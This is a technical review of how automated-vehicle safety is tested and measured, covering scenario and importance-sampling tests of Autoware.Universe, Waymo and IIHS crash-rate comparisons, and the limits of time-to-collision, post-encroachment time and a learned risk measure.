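One of the 14 situations in the first test is a cut-in, where a car from the next lane moves in ahead of the ego vehicle. Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic, and described each by the distance between the two vehicles and their relative speed when the other car began to move sideways. In a test case, the other car starts at a chosen distance and relative speed, holds its speed and does not react to the ego vehicle.

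The team graded the cases by required deceleration, the constant braking that would just prevent a collision:

required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

With a gap of 5 m, a closing speed of 3 m/s requires 0.9 m/s², 5 m/s requires 2.5 m/s² and 7 m/s requires 4.9 m/s². The boundaries between grades come from how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins:

| Grade | Required deceleration | Share of human braking |
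|---|---|---|
| Trivial | up to 0.27 m/s² | 20% |
| Low risk | 0.27–1.96 m/s² | 70% |
| Medium risk | 1.96–4.41 m/s² | 9% |
| High risk | 4.41–7.06 m/s² | 1% |
| Infeasible | above 7.06 m/s² | – |

The upper limit, 7.06 m/s², is the deceleration Liu and colleagues assumed tyres could achieve on a dry road. They left out the trivial and infeasible cases and chose 36 from the other three grades, sampling the high-risk range most densely. Random sampling would have produced mostly easy cases, because nine out of ten human drivers braked at less than 2 m/s².

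To draw conclusions about cut-ins they did not run, Liu and colleagues assume that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass cases with a similar distance and speed. The harder the case, the smaller the range of similar cases it covers. They chose enough cases to reach 95% confidence under this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary braking, but software can also fail in isolated cases. In the simulated traffic of the second test, Autoware.Universe got stuck in a roundabout only when another car was in one particular position relative to it, a failure that a fixed set of test cases could easily miss.

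### Six passes out of 14

The ego vehicle ran each case three times, and one collision in any run meant that it failed the whole situation. Autoware.Universe passed six:

| Situation | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 0% | Pass |
| Following a car | 0% | Pass |
| Car drifts over from the next lane | 0% | Pass |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk | 0% | Pass |
| Stopped car partly blocks the lane | 0% | Pass |
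| Traffic light | 0% | Pass |
| Turning left across traffic | 2.6% | Fail |
| Another car turns right in front | 2.8% | Fail |
| Entering a roundabout | 6.7% | Fail |
| Turning right | 32.4% | Fail |
| Another car enters the roundabout | 45.9% | Fail |
| Another car turns left in front | 55.6% | Fail |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 71.2% | Fail |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 78.8% | Fail |

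The pass rule is strict, since seven collisions in 273 runs were enough to fail the left-turn test, but the five worst results would fail under any sensible rule. The ego vehicle did not steer away in any of the 153 runs in which an oncoming car drifted into its lane.

A researcher who saw only how Autoware.Universe drives behind other cars would have thought it was a very cautious driver. When following at a steady speed, it kept a time headway of at least 5.5 seconds, whereas Liu and colleagues treat 0.9 to 2.2 seconds as normal for people. It stopped at least 7.4 m behind the car ahead. When cars cut in, it braked at an average of about 2 m/s², half of nuPlan's comfort limit.

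### Making rare dangers frequent without biasing the crash rate

Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, according to the records that Liu and colleagues use. If the ego vehicle drove as well as people do, a simulation of ordinary traffic would average about 330,000 miles between crashes, and it would need many crashes for a reliable estimate of the crash rate.

To simulate human drivers who make mistakes, the team first gave each driver a small chance, at each moment, of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. It then adjusted these chances until the mix of crash types resembled real crash records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the real rate, though the tuning makes this match weaker evidence that the simulation is realistic.

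The next step is to make dangerous moments more frequent. For each surrounding vehicle, the software multiplies the chance that a human would make a given manoeuvre by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the ego vehicle. It picks the vehicle with the highest total and makes its dangerous manoeuvres much more common, while the others keep driving normally. To remove the resulting bias, it gives each run a weight:

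weight = probability of the run in normal traffic ÷ its probability in the test

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one of every 10,000 encounters, and the ego vehicle crashes in 20% of these cut-ins. The true crash rate is then 1 in 50,000 encounters. If the test instead produces the dangerous cut-in in one of every ten encounters, 1,000 encounters contain 100 dangerous cut-ins and about 20 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.001, so together they count as 0.02 crashes in 1,000 encounters, which is the same rate of 1 in 50,000. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. Its estimate is unbiased only for the simulated traffic, so any error in how the simulated humans drive causes an error in the estimated crash rate.

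In about 3,500 laps of the simulated Mcity site, Autoware.Universe crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. This ratio is probably too high, because the simulation counts every collision while people leave many crashes unreported. If half of human crashes are missing from the records, the ratio falls to about 500. But the team also gave the software the exact positions of other road users, and detecting them with cameras and laser scanners would have added further errors. Neither problem matters much for a system this far from human performance, but either could reverse the result for a system that crashed 20% less often than people.

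The team also showed that the tests work with real vehicles. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed all ten cases on the track, five with a turning car and five with a pedestrian, at about 20 miles per hour. Ten cases are too few to conclude much about the Tesla.

### Grading caution as well as danger

Liu and colleagues fail the ego vehicle only if it collides, but they also use TTC and other margins to sort collision-free runs into five behaviour zones: aggressive, assertive, normal, conservative and ultra-conservative. They grade excess caution because unexpected braking endangers the drivers behind and overly cautious driving slows traffic.

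One of the measures is a normalised minimum TTC, which takes account of how difficult the situation was. The researchers calculate two reference values for each case. The first, T₀, is the minimum TTC of a vehicle that starts braking immediately and stops with a chosen clearance, usually 4 m. The second, T₁.₅, is the minimum TTC of one that starts 1.5 seconds later, a typical human reaction time. Then:

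normalised minimum TTC = (ln T₀ − ln minimum TTC) ÷ (ln T₀ − ln T₁.₅)

A result of 0 matches the immediate reaction and 1 matches the human one. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 24 m ahead of a car travelling at 8 m/s. To stop 4 m short, a car that reacts immediately brakes at 1.6 m/s², and its TTC never falls below 2.24 seconds. One that reacts 1.5 seconds later has 12 m left and must brake at 4 m/s², and its minimum TTC is 1.41 seconds. The zones for this case are:

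| Zone | Normalised value | Minimum TTC in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.5 or more | up to 1.12 s |
| Assertive | 1 to 1.5 | 1.12–1.41 s |
| Normal | 0 to 1 | 1.41–2.24 s |
| Conservative | −0.5 to 0 | 2.24–2.81 s |
| Ultra-conservative | below −0.5 | above 2.81 s |

Autoware.Universe did not collide in any of its 108 runs of the cut-in test. But the researchers rated its driving before the conflict ended as ultra-conservative in 85 runs (79%), assertive in 15, conservative in three, aggressive in three and normal in only two.

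These ratings depend heavily on one measure. A run counts as normal only if every measure is normal. On normalised minimum TTC alone, 98 runs fell in the ultra-conservative zone, but only 20 did on the smallest gap as a share of the starting gap, and 36 were normal on that measure. The TTC measure also has a mathematical problem in this test, where the reference clearance is 0 m instead of 4 m. If a car brakes at a constant rate and stops closing exactly as the gap reaches zero, its TTC also falls to zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. The software must use some cut-off, and a low one would make almost any run look ultra-conservative.

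The braking records are better evidence that the system overreacts. It braked about equally hard whether the cut-in was harmless or dangerous. Its average deceleration was between 1.65 and 2.07 m/s² in every run, while the calculated requirement ranged from 0.11 to 4.88 m/s². The cases also seem to have been easier than their grades implied. At least 43 runs were graded high-risk, meaning a requirement above 4.41 m/s², but only two turned out to need more than 2 m/s².

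### The crash record of a deployed fleet

For a fleet that has driven enough miles, nobody needs a simulation. Waymo compares its crashes with human benchmarks over the 271.3 million driverless miles that it completed by June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
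| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The intervals come from applying the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, to about three, 183 and 80 crashes, and treating the benchmark as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on only about three crashes.

The benchmark uses police-reported crashes and mileage of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because a two-car crash involves two human drivers but usually only one Waymo vehicle. Waymo also raises the injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashed vehicles per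 million miles, and the reduction would still be 74%.

The reduction varies by crash type. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. The figures are 93 and 7 for pedestrian crashes, and 72 and 2 for single-vehicle crashes. The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, where the figures are 169 and 88. These make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

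In most rear-end crashes involving an automated vehicle, another vehicle hits it from behind. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 across all US operators, most of them involving Waymo. In rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle 0.12 times for every time one struck them (95% interval 0.05–0.23). For human drivers the ratio is 1. Abrupt braking could contribute to this difference by making driverless vehicles easier to hit. Jang sees no sign of that, because driverless vehicles were stationary in 52% of the rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human drivers. This is weak evidence, since a car that is braking hard is still moving.

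Driverless cars are also often empty, so their crashes have fewer people to injure. Jang found nobody aboard in 52% of driverless crashes, and estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between automated vehicles and human drivers in how often a crash causes an injury. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes.

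An independent study supports Waymo's figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers first removed incidents that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes, which implies a 95% interval of about 60–76% for the reduction. Injury crashes were 81% lower, almost the same as in Waymo's own analysis. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the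 human one.

### What crash counts leave out

Researchers who use surrogate measures can accept all of these results and still object that crash counts come too late. Even a fleet with no serious-injury crashes must drive about 14 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below the benchmark of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, but it would still need weeks to show this for a single software release, and the public would already have been exposed to the risk. Waymo therefore pools its releases, so its figures are averages over several years of software, and it uses other methods to decide whether a new release is ready. It also has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths.

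*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that detecting a difference takes fewer miles when the events are more common or the difference is larger. Waymo's 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, but not in severe ones. Surrogate measures apply the same idea to even more frequent events. Crash rates cannot be used for most other operators, because US rules require them to report crashes but not miles. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo.

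Closed-loop simulation partly addresses the objection about delay, since the Mcity team estimated a crash rate without putting anybody at risk. But the estimate depends on simulated human drivers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing human driving accurately over long periods is still difficult.

Crash counts also give little information about causes. The Autoware developers could not tell what to repair from the figure of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. Liu and colleagues had to examine individual runs to find that the software kept going when it had the right of way, even when an aggressive driver was about to enter its path, and that it ignored traffic lights when predicting where other cars would go. Reporting the roundabout fault led to a fix.

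A crash count can also miss a weakness. In the hardest cut-in, the study calculated that the ego vehicle needed to brake at 4.88 m/s², but the vehicle braked at its usual average of about 2 m/s². The gap shrank to a fifth of its starting length, and the study recorded the run as a pass.

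## What the measures miss in lane changes and crossing paths

The one-lane formula for TTC needs a leader and a follower on the same line, so it does not cover a car that is starting to cut in from the next lane. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (Guo, Xie and Keyvan-Ekbatani, 2022) lists two weaknesses of the formula. It leaves out sideways motion, and it gives an infinite TTC when the cars' speeds match, which hides tailgating. At a junction, where paths cross, there may be no leader.

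### Three encounters that look safe

Two cars drive side by side at the same speed, 1 m apart, and one drifts towards the other at 1 m/s. They will touch in one second, but the one-lane TTC is infinite because their forward closing speed is zero.

In another encounter, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and a car that is 2 m/s faster cuts in 10 m ahead. The gap is growing, so the TTC is again infinite, but the time headway is only 10 ÷ 30 = 0.33 seconds. With a speed difference of 2 m/s, the gap takes ten seconds to reach 30 m, a headway of one second. If the car in front brakes at 6 m/s² just after cutting in, and the ego driver brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later, they collide about 2.4 seconds after the first car starts braking. A driving model that always cut in slightly faster than the car behind would repeatedly leave other drivers with such short headways without ever producing a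 short TTC.

Lateral acceleration does not fill the gap. In a smooth lane change, the car accelerates sideways and then slows its sideways motion again, roughly like one full sine wave. If the car moves a distance W in a time T, adding up the acceleration twice gives:

peak lateral acceleration = 2πW ÷ T²

A 3.5 m lane change in 5 seconds has a peak lateral acceleration of 2π × 3.5 ÷ 25 = 0.9 m/s², less than a fifth of nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.89 m/s². The peak is the same whether the next lane is empty or has a car in it. To exceed the limit, the driver would have to finish the lane change in less than about 2.1 seconds.

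One-lane TTC becomes finite once the other car counts as the leader, but that can be too late. Suppose the ego vehicle is 5 m/s faster than a car 15 m ahead in the next lane, and that car begins the same 5-second lane change. If neither driver reacts, the cars collide after 3 seconds. Software that assigns each car to a lane by its centre places the other car in the ego lane only after 2.5 seconds, when the gap is 2.5 m. The TTC then drops from infinity to half a second.

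Applying the one-lane formula to cars in the next lane as well would create the opposite problem by making normal overtaking look dangerous. When an overtaking driver is 10 m behind a car in the next lane and closing at 10 m/s, the formula gives a TTC of one second.

### Two-dimensional TTC

The repair by Guo and colleagues computes one time for each direction:

forward time = (forward distance − vehicle length) ÷ forward closing speed

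sideways time = (sideways distance − vehicle width) ÷ sideways closing speed

two-dimensional TTC = the smaller of the two

The forward distance is measured from front bumper to front bumper, and the sideways distance from centre line to centre line. Each time counts only if the cars would overlap in the other direction at that moment; otherwise it is treated as infinite. For the two cars drifting together, the sideways time is 1 second and the cars are level, so the two-dimensional TTC is 1 second.

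The overlap condition changes the result for the cut-in with the 15 m gap. After 1.5 seconds, the gap has shrunk to 7.5 m, so the forward time is 7.5 ÷ 5 = 1.5 seconds. If both cars are 1.8 m wide, they are still about 1.2 m apart sideways and closing at 0.9 m/s, so the sideways time is 1.3 seconds. But 1.3 seconds later the ego vehicle would still be about a metre behind the other car's rear bumper, so their sides could not touch. The two-dimensional TTC is therefore 1.5 seconds, which is correct, and it is available one second before the one-lane formula gives any warning.

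The collision conditions that Guo and colleagues print require only that the remaining forward distance be smaller than the vehicle's length. If the ego vehicle would already have passed the other car, that distance is negative and meets the condition, so software that uses the condition as printed would report a collision that cannot happen. Comparing the absolute value of the distance avoids this error.

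The other common definition, which nuPlan and NAVSIM use, is the time until the two vehicles' projected rectangular outlines first overlap. The two definitions give the same number for vehicles of the same size that point in the same direction. They differ when the headings differ, because the formulas of Guo and colleagues assume that the vehicles are aligned. A car crossing at right angles occupies about 1.8 m along the ego vehicle's road and 4.5 m across it, but the formulas swap these two dimensions.

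The error from ignoring a vehicle's heading grows with the vehicle's length. A 5-degree turn moves the far end of a 4.5 m car sideways by 0.4 m and the far end of a 14 m trailer by 1.2 m. Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, adjusted the formulas to account for heading and treated the tractor and the trailer as separate boxes. They simulated 30 random cut-ins in which a tractor-semitrailer moved in front of a car. Their formulas identified 14 of the 15 sideswipes, compared with 7 for those of Guo and colleagues, and did about as well as existing measures on rear-end collisions. Fifteen simulated sideswipes are a small sample, but a difference of seven is unlikely to be due to chance.

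*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* cites work from 2024 in which one-lane TTC values differed from those of fuller versions by roughly 20% even for cars following one another, including when the TTC was below 1.5 seconds. The fuller versions need each vehicle's heading and dimensions at every moment, so errors in these also affect the TTC.

### What constant heading leaves out

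Both definitions still assume that nobody changes speed or direction. At the start of a lane change this is badly wrong, because the sideways speed has barely begun to build up. Take two cars level with each other in the middle of 3.5 m lanes, and let one of them make the smooth 5-second lane change into the other:

| Time since the start | Sideways speed | Two-dimensional TTC | Actual time to contact |
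|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.13 m/s | 12.5 s | 2.0 s |
| 1.0 s | 0.48 m/s | 3.2 s | 1.5 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.92 m/s | 1.3 s | 1.0 s |
| 2.0 s | 1.27 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |

The two-dimensional TTC falls below 1.5 seconds about 1.4 seconds into the manoeuvre, when only one second remains before the collision. That is too late for a driver with a one-second reaction time to respond. The two-dimensional TTC is accurate only just before the collision, but it is still far better than the one-lane TTC, which stays infinite throughout.

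On a bend, assuming constant heading can be worse than using the one-lane formula. If the ego vehicle travels at 20 m/s on a curve with a radius of 200 m and a queue is standing 40 m ahead in its lane, the one-lane TTC is 2 seconds. A straight projection puts the ego vehicle 4 m off the curve by then, so it misses the queue and the two-dimensional TTC is infinite. This problem affects studies that use a limit of 3 or 4 seconds, but largely spares the benchmarks with limits of about 0.9 seconds, because the projection is only 0.8 m off after that time.

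Some versions of time-to-collision, including a second measure by Behera and colleagues, assume constant acceleration instead of constant speed. Behera and colleagues consider this reasonable for heavy vehicles, which change their acceleration slowly. But in the smooth lane change, the sideways acceleration reverses halfway through, so this assumption fails too.

### Anticipated collision time and post-encroachment time

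Venthuruthiyil and Chunchu proposed anticipated collision time in 2022. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, summarise it as:

anticipated collision time = shortest distance between the two road users ÷ rate at which that distance is shrinking

Anticipated collision time is the distance between two vehicles divided by the rate at which that distance is shrinking. It needs no separate forward and sideways times, and it works for any angle between the paths. For the cars drifting together, which are 1 m apart and closing at 1 m/s, it is 1 second. The measure assumes that the distance keeps shrinking at its present rate, which is different from assuming constant speed and heading. When a driver overtakes a car in the next lane, the distance between them shrinks quickly at first, then more slowly, and stops shrinking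 when they are level. If the driver is 10 m from drawing level, the speed difference is 10 m/s and the two paths are 1.7 m apart, the anticipated collision time is 1.0 second, although the cars will pass without touching.

Post-encroachment time applies when one road user crosses another's path:

post-encroachment time = time the second road user enters the shared area − time the first one leaves it

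An ego vehicle at 15 m/s is 30 m from a junction. A car crossing at 10 m/s clears the ego vehicle's path after 1.7 seconds, and the ego vehicle arrives after 2.0 seconds, so the post-encroachment time is 0.3 seconds. The vehicles' outlines never overlap, so the two-dimensional TTC is infinite, even though the near miss would frighten most people.

Post-encroachment time requires no assumption about constant speed or heading because it is the difference between two observed times. However, its value is known only after the encounter, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* stresses, so it cannot be used to warn anyone or trigger braking. It also includes the effect of any evasive action. If the crossing car in the example had been slower and had cleared the path after 2.5 seconds, the two vehicles would have been on course to collide. An ego driver who braked at 3 m/s² would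 have arrived after 2.8 seconds, again leaving a post-encroachment time of about 0.3 seconds. The measure therefore gives the same value for the original encounter, which needed no response, and for this one, which needed firm braking.

Time advantage is a prediction of post-encroachment time, computed while the road users are still approaching. That is early enough for a warning, but like time-to-collision, time advantage assumes that both road users will keep their current speed and path.

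The measures disagree about the encounters above:

| Encounter | One-lane TTC | Two-dimensional TTC | Anticipated collision time | Post-encroachment time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, drifting together | Infinite | 1 s | 1 s | None |
| Cut-in 10 m ahead by a faster car | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 0.33 s |
| Crossing car clears 0.3 s earlier | Undefined | Infinite | 1.8 s | 0.3 s |
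| Ordinary overtaking | Infinite | Infinite | 1.0 s | None |

In the cut-in, post-encroachment time equals time headway if the ego vehicle holds its speed, because both measure how soon it reaches the place the other car has just left. A two-dimensional TTC does not help assess that encounter, so researchers who use it in place of one-lane TTC still need headway.

### Learning what a normal gap looks like

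All of these formulas specify in advance how road users will move. Jiao and colleagues at Delft University of Technology instead had a neural network learn what gaps people normally keep, then measured how unusual a given gap is. Their generalised surrogate safety measure assumes that collisions develop out of safe interactions, as in the safety pyramid, and that a smaller gap in the same situation always means more risk.

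For any pair of road users, the network takes in their speeds, relative speed, headings and sizes, and the direction in which the other one lies. It outputs the distribution of distances that people keep in that situation, assumed to be lognormal, a skewed bell curve that cannot go below zero. The risk score is:

risk = log₁₀(ln 0.5 ÷ ln q)

where q is the share of ordinary gaps that are larger than the present one. The number inside the logarithm is how many times one would have to watch the same situation for the present gap to have an even chance of being the smallest seen. If half of all gaps are larger, the risk is 0. If 99% are larger it is 1.8, and if 99.9% are larger it is 2.8. One of the alert levels that Jiao and colleagues used was 2.52, which corresponds to about the closest 0.2% of gaps.

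The training data contained no crashes. It consisted of about 522,000 samples from each of three sources: uneventful driving from SHRP2, interactions between human drivers at American urban intersections, and lane changes from highD. Some versions of the network also received the weather, lighting, road surface and traffic density, or the speeds and turning of both road users over the previous 2.5 seconds.

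The test data came from the crashes and near-crashes in SHRP2. Jiao and colleagues reconstructed the motion of the participating car and at least one other road user for 6,664 of these events, and kept the 2,591 they considered reliable, including 110 crashes. Each event supplied one dangerous period with the road user involved in the conflict. Other road users seen earlier in the same recordings supplied 3,777 safe periods. A good measure should raise an alert in the dangerous periods but not in the safe ones.

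The main score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of dangerous periods that trigger an alert, precision is the share of alerts that are justified, and the curve plots precision against recall as the alert threshold changes. A perfect measure scores 1. Random alerts would score about 0.41, because 2,591 of the 6,368 periods were dangerous.

A second score considers only alert levels that catch at least 90% of the dangerous periods. It is the average share of safe periods without false alarms across those levels, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that no level could catch 90% without raising an alarm in almost every safe period. This score is more useful for safety, where a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

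| Measure | Area under precision-recall curve | Score at 90% detection or more | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned measure | 0.900 | 0.729 | 2.60 s |
| Emergency index | 0.842 | 0.251 | 2.26 s |
| Anticipated collision time | 0.824 | 0.561 | 2.78 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 0.818 | 0.139 | 2.83 s |
| Time advantage | 0.700 | 0.414 | 1.73 s |

The emergency index estimates how strong an evasive action would have to be. Every measure in this comparison used only the current motion of the two road users. The learned measure was trained only on German motorway lane changes from the highD dataset, yet it beat the formulas on American crashes and near-crashes. Warning times were calculated only from the events each measure caught, and were slightly longer for two-dimensional TTC.

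### Good behind another car, poor beside one

The overall scores combine very different kinds of events. Jiao and colleagues therefore also separated them by type:

| Type of event | Events | Area, learned measure | Area, two-dimensional TTC | 90% score, learned measure | 90% score, two-dimensional TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,787 | 0.858 | 0.869 | 0.887 | 0.452 |
| Adjacent lane | 611 | 0.771 | 0.698 | 0.608 | 0 |
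| Crossing or turning | 93 | 0.747 | 0.678 | 0.530 | 0 |
| Merging | 29 | 0.865 | 0.786 | 0.719 | 0 |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 31 | 0.851 | 0.697 | 0.313 | 0 |

In rear-end events, two-dimensional TTC was about as good as the learned measure by area, and the emergency index, at 0.911, was better than both. The abstract's claim that the learned measure consistently outperforms the others in all kinds of events is therefore too strong. In the rear-end events that are hardest to catch, though, the learned measure was clearly better, at 0.887 against 0.452.

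For the other event types, two-dimensional TTC scored zero at detection rates of 90% or more. For merging and crossing events it also scored zero at 80%, so it must have missed at least 6 of the 29 merging events and 19 of the 93 crossing events at any usable limit. The likely reason is that TTC is infinite when the two road users' outlines are not on course to overlap, and no limit can flag the encounter until somebody steers. Anticipated collision time, which is finite whenever two road users are getting closer, scored 0.334 for adjacent-lane events and 0.225 for merging events.

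The comparison by type was not quite fair, because the learned measure also used the weather, the road surface and the previous 2.5 seconds of motion, while two-dimensional TTC used only the present moment. Some of the learned measure's advantage in the next lane may therefore come from this extra information. The history matters because, as in the smooth lane change, a car whose sideways speed has been rising for half a second is more dangerous than its present sideways speed suggests.

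Jiao and colleagues looked at which inputs most influenced the learned score. In dangerous adjacent-lane events, the direction to the other road user most often ranked first. In dangerous crossing and turning events, the last 1.5 seconds or less of motion mattered most, while longer histories of about 2.5 seconds helped identify encounters as safe. These rankings describe how the network computes its score, not what causes crashes.

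The researchers also tested whether knowing the ego vehicle's current acceleration helps. It made almost no difference, except for a slight gain in area when the network already had the recent history. They suggest that the recent speeds already contain the information, and that measurement noise and smoothing blur the rest. This is evidence against using acceleration as a warning sign, but not against using hard braking to find near-crashes afterwards, because by then the braking has already happened.

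Adding highD lane changes to the training data steadily improved detection of adjacent-lane and merging events. Adding urban intersections improved detection of crossing events only up to about 10% of the available data, and performance fell beyond that. Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the network drifting away from what it had learned from the uneventful SHRP2 driving.

### How far to trust the Delft results

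The SHRP2 records do not identify the dangerous road user, so Jiao and colleagues chose one by a vote among the measures being tested. Each measure's vote went to the road user with the highest average risk during the dangerous period, provided the risk had been lower before. They kept an event in the test if one road user received more than a third of the votes and less than a third went against it.

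This procedure removed 47% of the 4,875 events that were otherwise suitable. The removed events were presumably those in which the measures disagreed or detected nothing, so every measure probably looks better than it would on all events. The vote may also favour the learned measure, because at least eight versions of it took part, against four formulas. If those versions tended to make the same mistakes, their votes could have selected the wrong road user, and they would then have scored well for matching that choice. Having a human analyst label even a few hundred events from video would show how much this matters.

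Road users who braked harder than 1.5 m/s² could not count as safe, so the safe periods also contained fewer harmless but abrupt moments than ordinary traffic does, and it is these moments that set off false alarms. The participating cars had radar only at the front, so the test included no conflicts with vehicles behind them.

The results are less certain for event types with few cases. Missing three of the 29 merging events is enough to put a measure below 90% detection. The result for adjacent-lane events is much firmer, since two-dimensional TTC must have missed at least 62 of 611. Near-crashes made up 96% of the events, so the study mainly shows how well each measure identifies encounters that people avoided by a sudden manoeuvre.

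The final version (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) appeared under the same title in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The main figures in its abstract are unchanged.

All the drivers in the test were human. An automated vehicle that kept smaller gaps than people usually do would receive a high risk score, even if it could react fast enough to make those gaps safe. The learned measure therefore has the same problem as the case for matching human drivers, because it measures how far driving departs from normal human behaviour rather than how dangerous it is.

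### Lane changes after a crash

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* how much a two-dimensional TTC can reveal about lane changes. They flew drones over a busy merging section in Nanjing during the morning peak on working days from October 2021 to October 2022. In more than 200 hours of video, they recorded 50 crashes and 1,374 lane changes by drivers who had to get around the crashed vehicles. For comparison, they took equal numbers of ordinary mandatory lane changes, made by drivers whose merging lane was ending, and ordinary discretionary ones, made by drivers who wanted a better lane, from the same site.

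For each lane change, they computed the two-dimensional TTC between the lane changer and the surrounding vehicles, using the outline definition, and kept the minimum:

| Type of lane change | Minimum TTC under 2 s | Minimum TTC under 1 s | Average duration | Average starting speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a crash | 41% | 16% | 18.5 s | 1.3 m/s |
| Mandatory | 16% | 6% | 12.4 s | 4.7 m/s |
| Discretionary | 9% | 4% | 10.9 s | 3.6 m/s |

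The video shows the cause. In 79.4% of the lane changes after a crash, at least one gap opened in the next lane and closed again because the driver behind it did not give way, compared with 28.6% of mandatory and 21.7% of discretionary lane changes. Drivers changing lanes after a crash were creeping while the traffic alongside moved much faster, and they often needed several attempts.

Lateral acceleration would rank these manoeuvres in the opposite order. If each were a single smooth move of 3.5 m lasting the average time for its type, the peak would be 0.06 m/s² for a lane change after a crash, 0.14 m/s² for a mandatory one and 0.19 m/s² for a discretionary one. Real drivers stop and start, so the true peaks are higher, but a long, hesitant lane change will usually be gentler than a quick one. A researcher who judged lane changes by comfort alone could therefore rate the most dangerous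 type as the smoothest.

Duration probably explains part of the difference in TTC. The minimum tends to be lower in longer encounters, and the lane changes after a crash took about 50% longer than the mandatory ones. The extra time alone is unlikely to make the share two and a half times as large. The figures come from a single merging section with unusually frequent crashes, where traffic was slow even on ordinary mornings, so the 41% can't be assumed to hold for lane changes at motorway speed.

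## What the measures miss at low speed

The Nanjing drivers who had to get around a crash started their lane changes at about 1.3 m/s, or walking pace. Drivers often move this slowly in queues, car parks and junction approaches, and around pedestrians. At such speeds, TTC can be infinite when two road users are almost touching, and short enough to suggest danger when light braking would prevent a collision.

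### Missed dangers and false alarms

If a car is stopped 10 cm from a pedestrian or from the next car in a queue, the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite. If the car then creeps forward at only 0.02 m/s, the TTC drops to 5 seconds, and at 0.1 m/s it is 1 second.

Errors in measured speed change TTC just as real movement does. The typical error in closing speed derived in Section 2, from one set of drone recordings, is 0.64 m/s. If that error also applied to stationary cars, two cars standing 0.9 m apart could have a measured TTC of 1.4 seconds in one frame and an infinite one in the next.

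Ordinary stops cause the opposite error. Suppose a driver approaches a standing queue, brakes steadily at 2 m/s² and stops 1 m behind the last car. With 2 m to go, the car is still moving at 2 m/s, so its TTC is 1 second. This is the lowest value of the approach, and in general:

minimum TTC = √(2 × final gap ÷ braking)

At this braking rate, a driver would have to stop at least 2.25 m behind the car ahead to keep the TTC above 1.5 seconds. The false alarm arises because TTC assumes constant speed while the driver is already braking. *HERMES* also notes this problem at urban junctions. *A Probabilistic Framework for Estimating the Risk of Pedestrian-Vehicle Conflicts at Intersections* (2022) gives the example of a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses. The car's speed changes throughout the turn, so TTC can overstate how serious the conflict is.

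### Required deceleration

Required deceleration, which the Mcity team used to grade cut-ins, removes many of these false alarms. For an obstacle that is standing still or moving at constant speed, it can also be calculated from the TTC:

required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap) = closing speed ÷ (2 × TTC)

The second form shows that if two encounters have the same TTC, the one with the higher closing speed needs harder braking. Compare a car creeping towards an obstacle in a car park with one approaching an obstacle on a fast road:

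| | Closing speed | Gap | TTC | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | 1 m/s | 1 m | 1 s | 0.5 m/s² |
| Fast road | 20 m/s | 40 m | 2 s | 5 m/s² |

The car park case is more urgent by TTC, but the driver on the fast road has to brake ten times as hard, which exceeds nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.05 m/s².

Required deceleration is also less affected by measurement errors at low speed, because it is proportional to the square of the closing speed. For the two stationary cars 0.9 m apart, the false closing speed of 0.64 m/s gives a required deceleration of only 0.2 m/s².

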